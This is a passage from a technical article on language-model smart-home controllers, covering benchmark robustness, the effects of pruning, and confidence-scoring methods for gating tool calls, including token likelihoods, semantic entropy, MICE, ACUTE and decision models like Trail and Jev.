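The fine-tuned generator beats Trail in every style. Both are almost perfect on the original wording and lose more than 20 points when a request states only a goal. The overall figures depend on the mix of styles, and only a tenth of the requests are goal-only. If a household used the implied-device and goal-only styles equally often, the same rates would give 81.8% for the generator and 76.0% for Trail.

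Even the goal-only results probably overstate how well the trained systems handle new wording. HomeBench's training and test sets share homes and sentence templates, and GPT-5 rewrote both in the same styles, so the fine-tuned model was trained on about 22,000 requests that resembled the test. The model with only a prompt had no such training, and its accuracy fell by 59 points between the original and goal-only requests. A stricter test would leave one style out of the training data, or use commands from people who had never seen the templates.

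On the other hand, some of the goal-only errors may be reasonable answers. The instructions to GPT-5 include "It is too bright in the kitchen" as a rewording of "Turn off the light in the kitchen." The correct answer in the key is still to turn the light off, although many people would expect the assistant to dim it. The best goal-only score, 79.5%, belongs to VCU-LLM, an earlier system that Masood and colleagues rebuilt with a 1-billion-parameter model and examples from the data. A model that small may have done well partly by learning which answers the key counts as correct.

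The rewriting also makes multi-part requests unusually easy for a controller to divide. GPT-5 had to keep the parts in order and begin each one after the first with "Also," which people rarely do when they ask for two things at once.

Masood and colleagues don't report results for acting and refusing separately for the four styles. Of the 15,476 requests, 6,586 are unsupported single requests, so a controller that always refused would have scored at least 42.6% before the researchers dropped any requests. The prompted model scored only slightly higher, at 49.5%.

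The share of unsupported requests also helps explain why AdaHome scored so differently in two tests. It got 86.7% of 30 direct commands right in the test by Lim and colleagues, but the version that Masood and colleagues rebuilt got 30.6% on Trek-Base. Lim's team had selected commands that suited the home's devices, and AdaHome's planning prompt offers no way to refuse a request. The two versions also used different language models, and 30 commands is a small sample, so the gap doesn't have a single cause.

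### The same words in a changed home

Trek-Robust, also by Masood and colleagues, has about 2,000 requests in nine categories. All start from Trek-Base requests, and nearly all the changes are to the home or its description. GPT-5 generated six categories and a program built the other three. One category has about 200 pairs in which the same request needs a different answer in each of two nearly identical homes. For instance, the second home may lack the device, or the device's range may end just short of the requested value.

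| What differs | Trail | Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| The registry hides a needed capability or lists it as unknown | 88.5% | 24.5% |
| The device's current state decides whether a change stays in range | 99.5% | 47.0% |
| The calls follow another system's naming | 91.5% | 60.0% |
| Two nearly identical homes need different answers | 85.1% | 79.9% |
| The device lacks the operation or has a new one | 67.0% | 62.0% |
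| The home is new, with new rooms and device types | 68.5% | 67.0% |
| Rooms or devices have new names, or a similar device is added | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| The registry is much longer | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| The registry is in another format or order | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| All | 85.3% | 69.8% |

The fine-tuned generator drops from 89.7% on Trek-Base to 69.8%, while Trail drops from 86.2% to 85.3%. Trail copes with fewer kinds of change than these averages suggest. Nearly all of its 15.5-point lead comes from the first three categories in the table. On the other six categories together, weighted by their approximate sizes, Trail scores about 82% and the generator about 81%.

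The difference in the second row comes mostly from which part of the system does the arithmetic. If the thermostat is at 21 and someone wants it 2 degrees cooler, Trail's code subtracts 2 and checks that 19 is within the permitted range. The generator has to do both while writing the call. A builder could instead have the generator output "lower by 2" and leave the subtraction and range check to ordinary code. This would probably remove much of the gap, but nobody has tested it on Trek-Robust.

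The first row covers commands that the registry shown to the controller doesn't support, even if the real device might. For example, the registry may omit the brightness operation for a lamp that can be dimmed. The answer key counts only a refusal as correct, because nothing in the registry justifies the call. The generator failed to refuse in most of these cases. Its score of 24.5% is bad for a controller that might manage a lock, but some of its wrong answers may have been calls that the real device would have carried out correctly. AdaHome, which had no way to refuse, scored 2.0%.

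In the third row, the generator makes errors because it recalls names from training, as the earlier experiments with renamed tools would predict. Trail doesn't rely on recall because it picks from the names in the current registry. VCU-LLM also selects its operations from the registry, and it scored 87.5%.

Neither system does well in new homes. Trail scores 68.5% and the generator 67.0%, a difference of only three requests out of 200. These homes have device types that HomeBench doesn't include, and most rooms contain several devices of the same type, such as a ceiling light and a desk lamp. Masood and colleagues also retrained Trail on 80 of the 100 original homes and tested it on the other 20. It scored 86.0%, compared with 85.9% for the version trained on all 100. Trail therefore has no trouble with new arrangements of familiar rooms and devices. The difficulty seems to come from unfamiliar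 devices and from telling similar ones apart.

Li and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HomeBench and found that it did about as well on beds and pet feeders, which were absent from its training, as on familiar devices. This result is more encouraging, but adding two device types to an otherwise familiar setting is a much milder change than moving to the new homes in Trek-Robust.

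The two systems' training also differed. The generator learned from about 22,000 whole requests, while Trail's model learned from 100,000 separate decisions, after earlier training on other kinds of decisions. Trek-Robust supports the claim that Trail's complete design copes better with certain changes, but it can't show how much of that is due to choosing from a list and how much to the training or the added code.

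### Retesting after shrinking the model

A builder may change the controller as well as the home, for example by pruning its model, which means removing parts so that it needs less memory and can run on cheaper hardware. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, a 2026 study from Amazon's Alexa group and the University of Washington, Zhang, Lange and colleagues pruned four Qwen models, retrained each on home-control examples, and tested them on HomeBench and two other command sets.

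Pruning a tenth of the model reduced average accuracy across the three test sets by less than 0.6% in seven of eight combinations of model and pruning method. Heavier pruning reduced accuracy steeply. On requests that mix possible and impossible parts, which only HomeBench includes, accuracy fell by about 10 points with each further tenth removed. Pruning caused errors in devices and values sooner than in operations, so a heavily pruned controller might correctly select the dimming operation but choose the wrong lamp or brightness.

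The most misleading result concerned refusals by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Possible requests refused | Impossible requests on which it took no action |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 7.7% | not reported |
| Half removed, by cutting whole layers | 56.2% | 86.8% |
| Half removed, by narrowing the layers | 80.8% | 99.9% |

In use, the last version would ignore four out of five valid commands, including commands to lock the door. Someone who tested it only on impossible requests would not see this and would conclude that it was almost perfectly safe.

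One model could be pruned much more heavily. It consists of many small "expert" networks, only a few of which process any one token, and removing 70% of the experts changed its average accuracy by a statistically insignificant 0.37%. Individual answers were less stable. Across ten versions with 0% to 90% of the experts removed, the model got 14.1% of HomeBench requests right in some versions and wrong in others. A builder who replaces or compresses a model should therefore compare the old and new versions command by command, especially for the lock, because the average could stay the same even if the model got better at controlling the lamps and worse at controlling the door.

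### Commands from real users

The commands in HomeBench, Trek-Base and Trek-Robust all came from a program and a language model. In *MiCU*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 9,000 hand-labelled commands, mostly for lights, from the logs of Xiaomi's home app in China. A conventional rule-based system got 66.3% of them right, DeepSeek-R1 got 73.1%, and the researchers' own 4-billion-parameter model, trained partly on other commands from the logs, got 94.6%.

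In one of their examples, a user who wants more light asks for "Bright mode" on a desk lamp that has no such mode. This request would be hard to invent from a list of device calls. By HomeBench's logic, it asks for a missing function and should be refused, but a person would turn up the lamp. Synthetic test sets tend to treat requests for anything the device lacks as impossible, whereas real users often have the wrong name for something the device can do.

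Real commands also get shorter. In a pilot study in real homes, *PEC-Home* (2026) found that users left out the room and the operation as they built up shared context with the assistant. The tested models, including GPT-4o, did worse as commands became more abbreviated, even with fine-tuning or access to earlier exchanges. GPT-5's instructions for Trek-Base, by contrast, encouraged politeness, which adds words to a command.

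Masood and colleagues tested some of this dependence on context in a third data set, Trek-Memory, which includes follow-ups such as "turn it off" and nicknames for devices. On the 2,895 turns added to test memory, the fine-tuned generator got 42.5% right even with the whole conversation in its prompt. Trail got 27.7% without its memory component and 75.6% with it. These turns came from templates that GPT-5 reworded, so they too only approximate what people say.

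None of these studies tested the same controller on both synthetic rewordings and matching commands from real users, so the size of the shortfall is unknown. *PEC-Home* reports that privacy constraints prevented large-scale collection of real data, and Han and colleagues often could not tell from their logs what a user had meant. User corrections are a weak substitute for labels. When Xiaomi deployed the new model, accuracy as judged by human auditors rose by 32.05%, but the rate at which users corrected the assistant fell by only 1.57%. Many people apparently put up with a wrong action or fix it by hand.

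A builder can avoid part of this problem by recording commands from a few consenting households and asking the speakers the same day what they wanted. Even a hundred of these commands, kept out of training and left unedited, would test how the controller handles real speakers' wording, which another thousand rewordings by GPT-5 would not.

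## Getting a confidence score from a generated tool call

A confidence gate needs a score for each call before the software executes it, and a test set gives only the controller's overall error rate. When a language model writes the call as text, the score can come from its token probabilities, repeated attempts at the same command, the model's own assessment of its answer, or the network's activations.

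### Scores from token probabilities

Suppose someone says "good night, secure the front door" and the model writes `front_door.lock.unlock()` in 12 tokens. Eleven tokens have a probability of 1. The remaining token, which selects the unlock operation, has a probability of 0.62, and the lock operation has a probability of 0.38.

The probability of the whole call is the product of its token probabilities, which is 0.62 here. Software usually works with logarithms. The negative log-likelihood of a token with probability p is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p falls. For the operation token it is 0.478. The common scores differ only in how they combine these values over the n tokens of a call.

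| Score | Formula | Value for this call | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | −ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln pₙ | 0.478 | 0.62 |
| Average | the sum divided by n | 0.040 | 0.96 |
| Worst token | the largest single −ln p | 0.478 | 0.62 |

The average hides the doubt about the operation, so a gate that used it with a threshold of 0.9 would let this call unlock the door. The same gate would block the call if it used the sum or the worst token. A wordier format makes the problem worse, because if the same call took 60 tokens, with the same doubt about the operation, the average would be 0.99.

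The sum has the opposite weakness, because extra tokens can lower the product but never raise it. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 12-token call scores 0.89 and a 60-token call scores 0.55. Some of that penalty is justified, since a request that sets both a lamp and the thermostat gives the model two chances to make a mistake, but some of it reflects only the length of the notation. The worst-token score avoids this problem, but it treats a call with one doubtful token the same as a call with three.

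All three scores take almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities as it writes. The builder needs software that exposes the probabilities from before the decoding constraint is applied, because constrained decoding can inflate the score. In the earlier example of the missing bedroom air conditioner, it raised the probability of `living_room` from 0.12 to 0.60, so the score should use 0.12.

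Written reasoning can also inflate the score. If a model's reasoning ends with "so the door should be unlocked", the operation token that follows may have a probability near 1, even if the model could easily have reasoned differently and locked the door. A score computed only from the call does not reflect that uncertainty in the reasoning.

### Entropy over repeated samples

Sampling looks for doubt by giving the model the same command several times. At temperature 1, the model picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so in ten attempts at the lock command it would write the unlock call about six times and the lock call about four times. The software groups the attempts by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups:

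```
H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …)
```

Here q₁ is the share of attempts in the first group, q₂ the share in the second, and so on. Ten attempts split six to four give 0.67, ten with the same meaning give 0, and ten with all different meanings give 2.30. This measure is called semantic entropy. The version here counts the attempts in each group, and another weights each attempt by its probability.

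The grouping matters because two calls can look different and do the same thing, such as when they list the same arguments in a different order. For ordinary prose, semantic entropy uses a second language model to judge whether two answers imply each other. This works badly for tool calls. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tried it on calls from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and got an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.75 when they grouped only calls with identical text. Across eight models, they did slightly better than identical-text grouping by parsing each call and comparing the function and its arguments, ignoring argument order.

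Instead of computing entropy, a builder can use the share of attempts in the largest group, which is 0.6 for the lock command. In tests by Ye and colleagues, this share ranked calls about as well as the version of semantic entropy that counts attempts. Neither needs token probabilities, so both work with hosted models that don't reveal them. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026) trains a classifier on the disagreement between repeated calls, then replaces calls that are probably wrong with an abstention.

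Repeated sampling requires extra generation. Ye and colleagues needed about 40 minutes to get one answer to each of 1,240 requests from all eight models, and three hours to get ten answers to each request.

### Asking the model about its own call

A builder can also show the model its proposed call and ask whether it is correct. In the P(True) method, the prompt contains the request, the available functions and the proposed call, and asks the model to answer "A" for true or "B" for false. The score is the probability of "A" as the next token, so the software doesn't have to interpret a written opinion. The version Ye and colleagues tested also showed the model ten sampled calls as alternatives and two worked examples, one right and one wrong. It therefore required ten samples plus one further run of the model.

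Stated confidence is simpler. The model writes a number, either with the call or in reply to a second question. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a second prompt to get an integer from 0 to 100. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) instead has the model give several candidate answers to a math problem, with confidences that add up to 1. The candidates must include "None of the above". In a home controller, that format would let the model assign confidence to "None of the above" when the registry has no suitable device.

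Any model can state its confidence, but the number is generated text and need not match the probabilities of the tokens in the call. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that models tend to give high, round numbers and to be overconfident. In their own experiments with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Those tasks are much longer than a command to dim a lamp, and Ye and colleagues did not include stated confidence in their comparison. A builder who wants to use stated confidence should first compare it with the summed likelihood on the home's own test commands.

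### Eight models on the Berkeley tasks

Ye and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and Apple, published their comparison in April 2026. They tested eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters (four Qwen, three Gemma and one Ministral) on requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

The main set has 1,000 requests that the supplied functions can satisfy. In 400, the model has one function and must call it once. The other 600 require it to choose among several functions, write several calls, or both. Ye and colleagues combined these tasks because a deployed system would normally use one threshold for all of them, and a score that ranks calls well within each task may rank them badly across tasks.

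They also added 240 requests for which the only function supplied was unsuitable. A correct refusal contains no call to score, so they kept only the requests where a model made a call anyway (37 to 215, depending on the model). They excluded calls that software could not parse, since those would never run.

The table gives the mean AUROC over the eight models.

| Score | Feasible requests | With impossible requests added | Extra generation |
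|---|---|---|---|
| Summed negative log-likelihood | 0.76 | 0.78 | none |
| Worst token | 0.72 | 0.74 | none |
| Average per token | 0.71 | 0.77 | none |
| Semantic entropy, identical text grouped | 0.72 | 0.74 | ten samples |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.68 | 0.75 | ten samples |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.71 | ten samples and a check |
| Number of tokens in the call | 0.61 | 0.49 | none |

An AUROC of 0.76 means that a randomly chosen right call has a better score than a randomly chosen wrong call 76% of the time. The best score is therefore useful but makes many mistakes. The last row is a control that uses only the length of the call. On feasible requests it does better than chance, so the summed score may succeed partly because longer calls are harder to get right.

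On feasible requests, the summed score's lead over semantic entropy is uncertain. The better grouping method raises semantic entropy's result to 0.74, and with only eight models, the remaining difference could easily be chance. The lead is statistically significant on the sets that include impossible requests. When Ye and colleagues combined those requests with only the simplest feasible task, the summed score beat semantic entropy on all eight models. A household will certainly ask for things its devices can't do, so this result favors the summed score, which takes less computation.

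None of these scores reliably detects a confident misjudgment. *T-Lens* (2026), a study of when to withhold tool calls, notes that a model can make an inappropriate call because it is unsure or because it misjudges whether a tool applies. For example, a model might respond to "turn on the bedroom AC" by changing the living-room thermostat. If it gave every token a probability of 0.99, the likelihood would be high and repeated samples would agree.

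The per-token average was the most poorly calibrated score. It was heavily overconfident, as the 12-token example suggests. The product of the probabilities was underconfident, since calls were right more often than it indicated. The worst-token score came closest to the actual success rates.

P(True) had a more awkward fault, because accuracy did not rise steadily with the score. Calls scoring near 0.2 were right about 75% of the time, those near 0.5 about 63%, and those near 0.8 about 90%, and accuracy fell again at higher scores. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 would have rejected calls that were more likely to be right than some of the calls it kept.

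### Why repeated samples add little

Sampling works well for written answers to factual questions, where a model that doesn't know the answer tends to give a different one each time. A tool call leaves much less room for variation. Across the eight models, the average token probability was 0.97 on the function-calling tasks and 0.71 on a set of ordinary questions. Ten samples fell into an average of 3.4 groups for the tool calls and 6.4 for the questions.

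Ye and colleagues found that most tokens have a probability close to 1 and that usually fewer than five are doubtful, so the average of 0.97 does not mean that every token is slightly doubtful. If the only doubtful token in a call has a probability of 0.97, all ten samples will agree about 74% of the time. When they agree, the entropy is 0, the same as for a token with a probability of 0.9999, but the likelihood still distinguishes the two calls.

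In one example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had to look up the value of a sculpture and added an argument, `year=1882`, that did not belong in the call. The token probabilities showed slight uncertainty at that point. But the alternatives were either much less likely or meant the same thing, such as a different kind of quotation mark, so all the samples repeated the mistake.

Raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 increased the AUROC of semantic entropy by up to 0.04, and using 30 samples instead of 10, which takes more compute, increased it by up to 0.03. With either change, semantic entropy matched or slightly exceeded the summed likelihood on feasible requests but still did worse on the sets that included impossible ones. If the model writes out its reasoning before the call, repeated sampling can also reveal uncertainty that doesn't show in the final call's token probabilities,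 an advantage this comparison doesn't measure.

### Counting only the tokens that matter

A related problem is that the likelihood drops when the model is uncertain about details that don't affect the action. A model might assign a probability of 0.95 to the right brightness value but split its probability 60 to 40 between single and double quotation marks elsewhere in the call. Multiplying 0.95 by 0.6 gives 0.57, although either quotation mark would produce the same action.

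Ye and colleagues therefore wrote a short program that keeps only the tokens that determine whether a call is correct. These tokens determine whether the model calls or refuses, which function and parameters it selects, what values it gives, and whether it ends the call or starts another. The program drops punctuation that the format requires and, once the first token of a name identifies it, the rest of that name. In the four-device home, it would keep the first token of `set_brightness` and drop the others. The program uses only the form of the output, so it needs no labelled examples, though each output format needs its own version.

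This raised the mean AUROC of the summed score from 0.76 to 0.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. It improved calibration more. The calibration error, a smoothed average of the gap between the scores and the actual success rates, fell from 0.147 to 0.091 for the summed score and from 0.075 to 0.053 for the worst-token score. Builders may as well make the change, since it takes little work and does no apparent harm, but it is unlikely to catch many more wrong calls.

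### Withholding the least certain calls

Ye and colleagues also scored each call by the summed likelihood of its meaningful tokens and measured how much accuracy improves when the software withholds the 30% of calls with the worst scores. The last two columns below are calculated from their rounded accuracy figures.

| Requests | Accuracy of all calls | Accuracy of the 70% that remain | Wrong calls withheld, per 100 | Right calls withheld, per 100 |
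|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function, one call | just under 92% | 96% | about 5 | about 25 |
| Several functions, one call | 90% | 95% | 6 or 7 | 23 or 24 |
| One function, several calls | 84% | 90% | about 9 | about 21 |
| Several functions, several calls | 79% | 86% | about 11 | about 19 |
| All of these, with impossible requests | 80% | 90% | about 13 | about 17 |

The most relevant row for a simple home command is the one where the model chooses among several functions and makes one call. There the gate stops about two thirds of the wrong calls, but more than three quarters of the calls it withholds are right. If the assistant asks a question whenever the gate withholds a call, people will answer many unnecessary questions. The tradeoff is better when impossible requests are included, because there are more wrong calls to catch.

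With a perfect confidence score, all wrong calls would be withheld before any correct ones. On the combined feasible requests, the summed likelihood of the meaningful tokens achieved 44% of the improvement over random withholding that was possible with a perfect score, across all withholding rates up to 30%. Semantic entropy with the better grouping achieved 43%, so the difference between the two scores here is small compared with how far both fall short of a perfect one.

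A much stricter gate still lets errors through. When Ye and colleagues kept only the best-scoring 10% of calls, about 97% of the calls on feasible requests were right, and about 95% when they included impossible requests. That error rate could be acceptable for lamps, but not for a lock, which would open wrongly on 3% of the calls that passed its gate. The gate would also block nine commands out of ten.

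These results come from eight small models from 2024 or 2025, the largest with 12 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues could not run the largest open models on their hardware, and providers of the leading hosted models tend not to reveal token probabilities. The results are still useful for home systems, because small models are the most likely to run inside a house. But the Berkeley requests are for tasks such as calculating the area of a triangle or playing a song, and the study doesn't show how well the scores would rank calls chosen from a registry full of similar lamps.

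### MICE: comparing the layers of the model

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Normally, the model computes its output from the last layer's activations alone. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) tested whether the earlier layers can help predict errors in tool calls. They hypothesized that a call that forms gradually over many layers is more trustworthy than one that changes abruptly near the end, even if both have the same final token probabilities.

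Their method, MICE (model-internal confidence estimators), works in four steps:

1. The model writes its tool call as usual, at temperature 0.
2. The software takes the activations from each earlier layer and converts them into tokens as if that layer were the last. A model with 32 layers therefore yields 31 preliminary versions of the call. The early ones are mostly gibberish.
3. A separate language model compares each preliminary version with the final call and gives the pair a similarity score.
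4. A small classifier takes these similarity scores and the product of the final token probabilities, leaving out tokens that only provide formatting. It returns the probability that the call is right.

The classifier has to learn from labelled calls. Subramani and colleagues trained it on 1,500 calls covering 50 tools and tested it on another 750. They did this separately for three Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

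The scores were judged partly by expected tool-calling utility, which measures what a gate gains or loses by acting on them. A right call earns 1 point, doing nothing earns 0, and a wrong call loses a number of points that depends on the task. The penalties tested were 1/9, 1 and 9 points, for which the best confidence thresholds are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

As an example, the table gives the average points per command for the earlier hypothetical controller, which got 57 of its 60 high-scoring calls and 24 of the other 40 right.

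| Cost of a wrong call | Execute all 100 calls | Execute only the 60 high-scoring calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 9 | −0.90 | 0.30 |

This controller does better without the stricter gate when it operates lamps, because mistakes there do little harm. If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the same calls do far more harm than good overall unless the gate holds back the doubtful ones.

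Subramani and colleagues compared MICE with the raw product of the token probabilities and with a version of that product recalibrated to match success rates in the training data. Each cell below lists results for Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, in that order.

| Score | Calibration error | Utility when a wrong call costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.184, 0.229, 0.312 | −0.323, −0.579, −1.528 |
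| The same, recalibrated | 0.039, 0.032, 0.027 | 0, 0, 0 |
| MICE with a random forest | 0.040, 0.032, 0.041 | 0.024, 0.023, 0.013 |

The unadjusted product was dangerously overconfident on these tasks but underconfident in the Berkeley tests, so a builder can't correct it with a fixed rule. Recalibration corrected the scores, but the gate then withheld every call when wrong calls carried the heaviest penalty. In *Harnessing the Latent Space*, Subramani (2026) attributes this to the recalibrated scores clustering around the overall success rate.

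MICE was about as well calibrated as the recalibrated product, and its scores varied enough to be useful. Its advantage was statistically significant for all three models when the penalty for a wrong call was 1 point, and for the two larger models when the penalty was 9. At the lowest penalty, the best policy is to execute nearly every call, and the choice of score made no significant difference.

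The gains at the highest penalty for wrong calls are small. A utility of 0.024 over 750 commands is 18 points. That could come from 18 right calls and no wrong ones, or from 108 right calls and 10 wrong ones, which would be very different results for a door lock. Anyone reporting this metric for a home should also give the number of right and wrong calls the gate allowed.

The models in this test were also much less accurate than any controller people would install. The results at the lowest cost imply that they got only about 30% to 42% of the commands exactly right, which gives a classifier plenty of errors to learn from. But a controller that is right 95% of the time would make only about 75 errors in 1,500 labelled calls, and few or none of those might involve the lock.

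Subramani and colleagues also tested MICE on unfamiliar tools, which matters for homes that acquire new devices. They trained it on 49 of the 50 tools, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every tool. Its results fell only to the level of the recalibrated product, which had seen examples of all 50, but MICE lost the advantage that justified its extra work.

### Cheaper estimators from activations

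MICE is computationally intensive because its similarity comparisons require a second language model to process dozens of strings for every call. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that avoids these comparisons by feeding a compressed version of the activations and the product of the token probabilities into a random forest. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, writing a call took an average of 15.75 seconds and scoring it added 0.00007 seconds.

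ACUTE also comes with a new utility measure, which gives credit for withholding a wrong call as well as for executing a right one. At a threshold t, it is:

```
((1 − t) × right calls executed + t × wrong calls withheld)
÷ ((1 − t) × all right calls + t × all wrong calls)
```

This measure ranges from 0, for a gate that gets every decision wrong, to 1, for a gate that gets every decision right. With a threshold of 0.9, the hypothetical controller gets 0.80. A gate that withholds all 100 calls gets 0.68, so a useless controller can still get a fairly high value.

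On a set of general tool-calling requests, the product of the token probabilities scored 0.53, the recalibrated product 0.78 and the best version of ACUTE 0.88. These scores are averages over all thresholds and six models with 3 to about 14 billion parameters. That version of ACUTE had a calibration error of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the recalibrated product. Recalibration gave slightly more accurate confidence scores, but ACUTE was better at separating right calls from wrong ones, which is what a gate has to do.

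ACUTE may also need fewer labelled calls. On a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, most versions of ACUTE did better with 25 training examples than the recalibrated product did with 1,000. MICE needed about 300 examples before it overtook a recalibrated score trained on its full data set. A household could label 25 calls in an evening, but if the controller is accurate, those calls might include only one error, which is too few to learn from. The builder would have to look for commands that the model gets wrong.

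Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, also use activations from the run that produces the call. Their detector looks for wrong tools, malformed arguments and results the model makes up instead of calling a tool. It was right up to 86.4% of the time. That figure is hard to apply to a home. If the controller made errors on 13.6% of commands, a detector that approved every call would also be right 86.4% of the time.

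All these estimators need access to the model's activations, which rules out most hosted models but not one that runs on the household's own computer. They are also model-specific, and MICE and ACUTE both train a separate classifier for each model. If the builder prunes the controller's model or replaces it with a newer one, the old classifier's scores are no longer valid until someone collects labelled calls from the new model and retrains the classifier.

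## Scoring a list of allowed actions

The methods described so far score a call after the model has written it. A controller with a closed list of operations can instead give that list to a decision model, which returns a probability for each item. The chosen action's probability is its score, which quotation marks and long names can't distort.

### The interface that Jev introduced

*SO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of decision models, defines a request as a state, a question and a set of permitted outcomes. The model returns a probability for each outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1. For example, the state could be the command "good night, secure the front door", the question which operation the person wants, and the outcomes lock, unlock and none of these. The model writes no text, so it needs only one pass through the network and the software has nothing to parse.

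TypeSafe AI, a company in San Francisco, introduced this interface in September 2026 with Jev, a model that it hosts. Jev accepts three types of question. "Choice" picks one of several options, "Score" places something on an ordered scale, and "Noul" gives the probability that a statement is true. A home controller mostly needs Choice, but Noul could check a statement such as "this person wants the door unlocked". The evaluation in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) took 346,009 requests and cost less than $10.

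*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), written by TypeSafe's founder, claims that Jev "can't hallucinate". This is true in the narrow sense that Jev can't return an option that isn't on the list. But the list for a front door includes both `lock` and `unlock`, and nothing in the interface prevents the model from choosing the wrong one.

OpenAI and Liquid AI now also host decision models, and several open ones can run inside a house. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest decision models matched or beat fast commercial language models on single decisions, with better-calibrated probabilities and a quarter of the delay. Small ones rarely succeeded at tasks that required a series of actions. A model for a home will probably be small, so a builder should give it short, separate choices.

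### Three ways to get the probabilities

TypeSafe hasn't disclosed how Jev computes its probabilities, but the developers of open models have disclosed their methods. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) lists several, including these three.

*Letter logits.* The software labels each option with a letter and puts the whole question in a prompt. In the example in *GLiDE* (2026), the prompt ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. For the lock, it might look like this:

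```
Command: good night, secure the front door
Which operation does this command ask for?
(A) lock  (B) unlock  (C) none
Answer: (
```

The network gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit. The software takes only the logits for A, B and C, raises e to the power of each, and divides each result by their total. If the logits are 1.10, 1.79 and 0, the exponentials are about 3, 6 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The most probable action would then be B, unlocking the door, which is the wrong one.

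*Option markers.* Laya, an open model, reads the command and all the options together, with a special marker token beside each option. The network produces a list of numbers at each marker, and a small trained layer turns that list into the option's score. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives a general formula for this kind of scoring:

```
zᵢ = w · (h ⊙ hᵢ) + b
```

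Here h represents the command, hᵢ represents option i, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. Training determines w and b. The software converts the scores zᵢ into probabilities the same way it converts the logits.

*Pointer heads.* Kev, another open model, adds a small component that points to one of the options in the input instead of predicting a letter. In the usual design, this component compares the network's internal values at the answer position with those for each option and scores the closest match highest.

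All three methods divide the probability among the listed options even when none of them fits, which is the same danger that constrained decoding creates. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave three hosted decision models lists of tools that left out every suitable one. On the lists they answered, the models' average confidence in their chosen tool was between 0.74 and 0.80. A gate with a threshold of 0.7 would have let many of those choices through.

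When "none of the above" was added to lists of tools unrelated to the request, the models chose it for 93% to 98% of the lists. They did much worse when the wrong options were plausible. Given the facts of a court case and ten legal articles, none of which had been violated, they chose "none of the above" only 7% to 37% of the time. A request for an air conditioner that the home doesn't have may be closer to the court cases if the home has a thermostat, because the thermostat is a plausible wrong option.

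### Trail's algorithm

Trail, the system by Masood and colleagues, uses an open decision model called JevK5, which reads letter logits. It doesn't put every operation in one list. It asks for the room, then for a device in that room, then for an operation on that device. In outline, the algorithm is:

```
for each command in the request:
    position = the whole home
    score = 1
    while position is not an operation:
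        options = everything at this position, plus "none"
        p = the model's probability for each option
        best = the most probable option other than "none"
        score = score × p(best)
        position = best
    if score < 0.27: refuse
    otherwise: work out the argument and make the call
```

The first line splits a request such as "lock the front door and turn off the balcony light" into two commands, which Trail handles separately. The registry supplies the options for each command. In the four-device home, the room options are the living room, the balcony, the front door and "none". If the model picks the front door, it next chooses between the lock and "none", and finally among `lock`, `unlock` and "none". A device that serves the whole house, such as a robot vacuum, appears under every room.

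This arrangement keeps the lists short. A home with 10 rooms, 5 devices in each room and 3 operations per device has 150 operations, but Trail's three questions contain 18 real options in total. Each option is labelled with one capital letter, so a single question can't offer more than 26. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) mentions another decision model that rejects any question with more than ten options. The four-device home has nine operations, so a single list would work just as well there.

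Although Trail asked an average of 5.4 separate questions per request on 500 Trek-Base requests, its median time was 0.166 seconds, compared with 0.531 seconds for the fine-tuned model that writes calls. The advantage almost disappears for long requests. The slowest tenth took at least 0.80 seconds with Trail and 0.90 seconds with the fine-tuned model.

Suppose a person says "good night, secure the front door" and the model returns these probabilities:

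| Question | Probabilities | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Which room? | front door 0.90, living room 0.04, balcony 0.02, none 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Which device? | lock 0.95, none 0.05 | 0.855 |
| Which operation? | unlock 0.60, lock 0.30, none 0.10 | 0.513 |

The final score is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.513. This is above 0.27, so Trail unlocks the door. If the probabilities are well calibrated, commands with this score lead to the wrong action about 49% of the time.

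Trail works out an argument only after this check. Locking and unlocking need no argument. Ordinary code handles stated numbers and relative changes such as "2 degrees cooler". For "a bit warmer", the decision model first chooses from a few evenly spaced temperatures and then from the values around its choice. For a setting such as a fan's mode, it chooses from the device's list of modes. Trail refuses if the value is out of range.

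### Teaching the model to choose "none"

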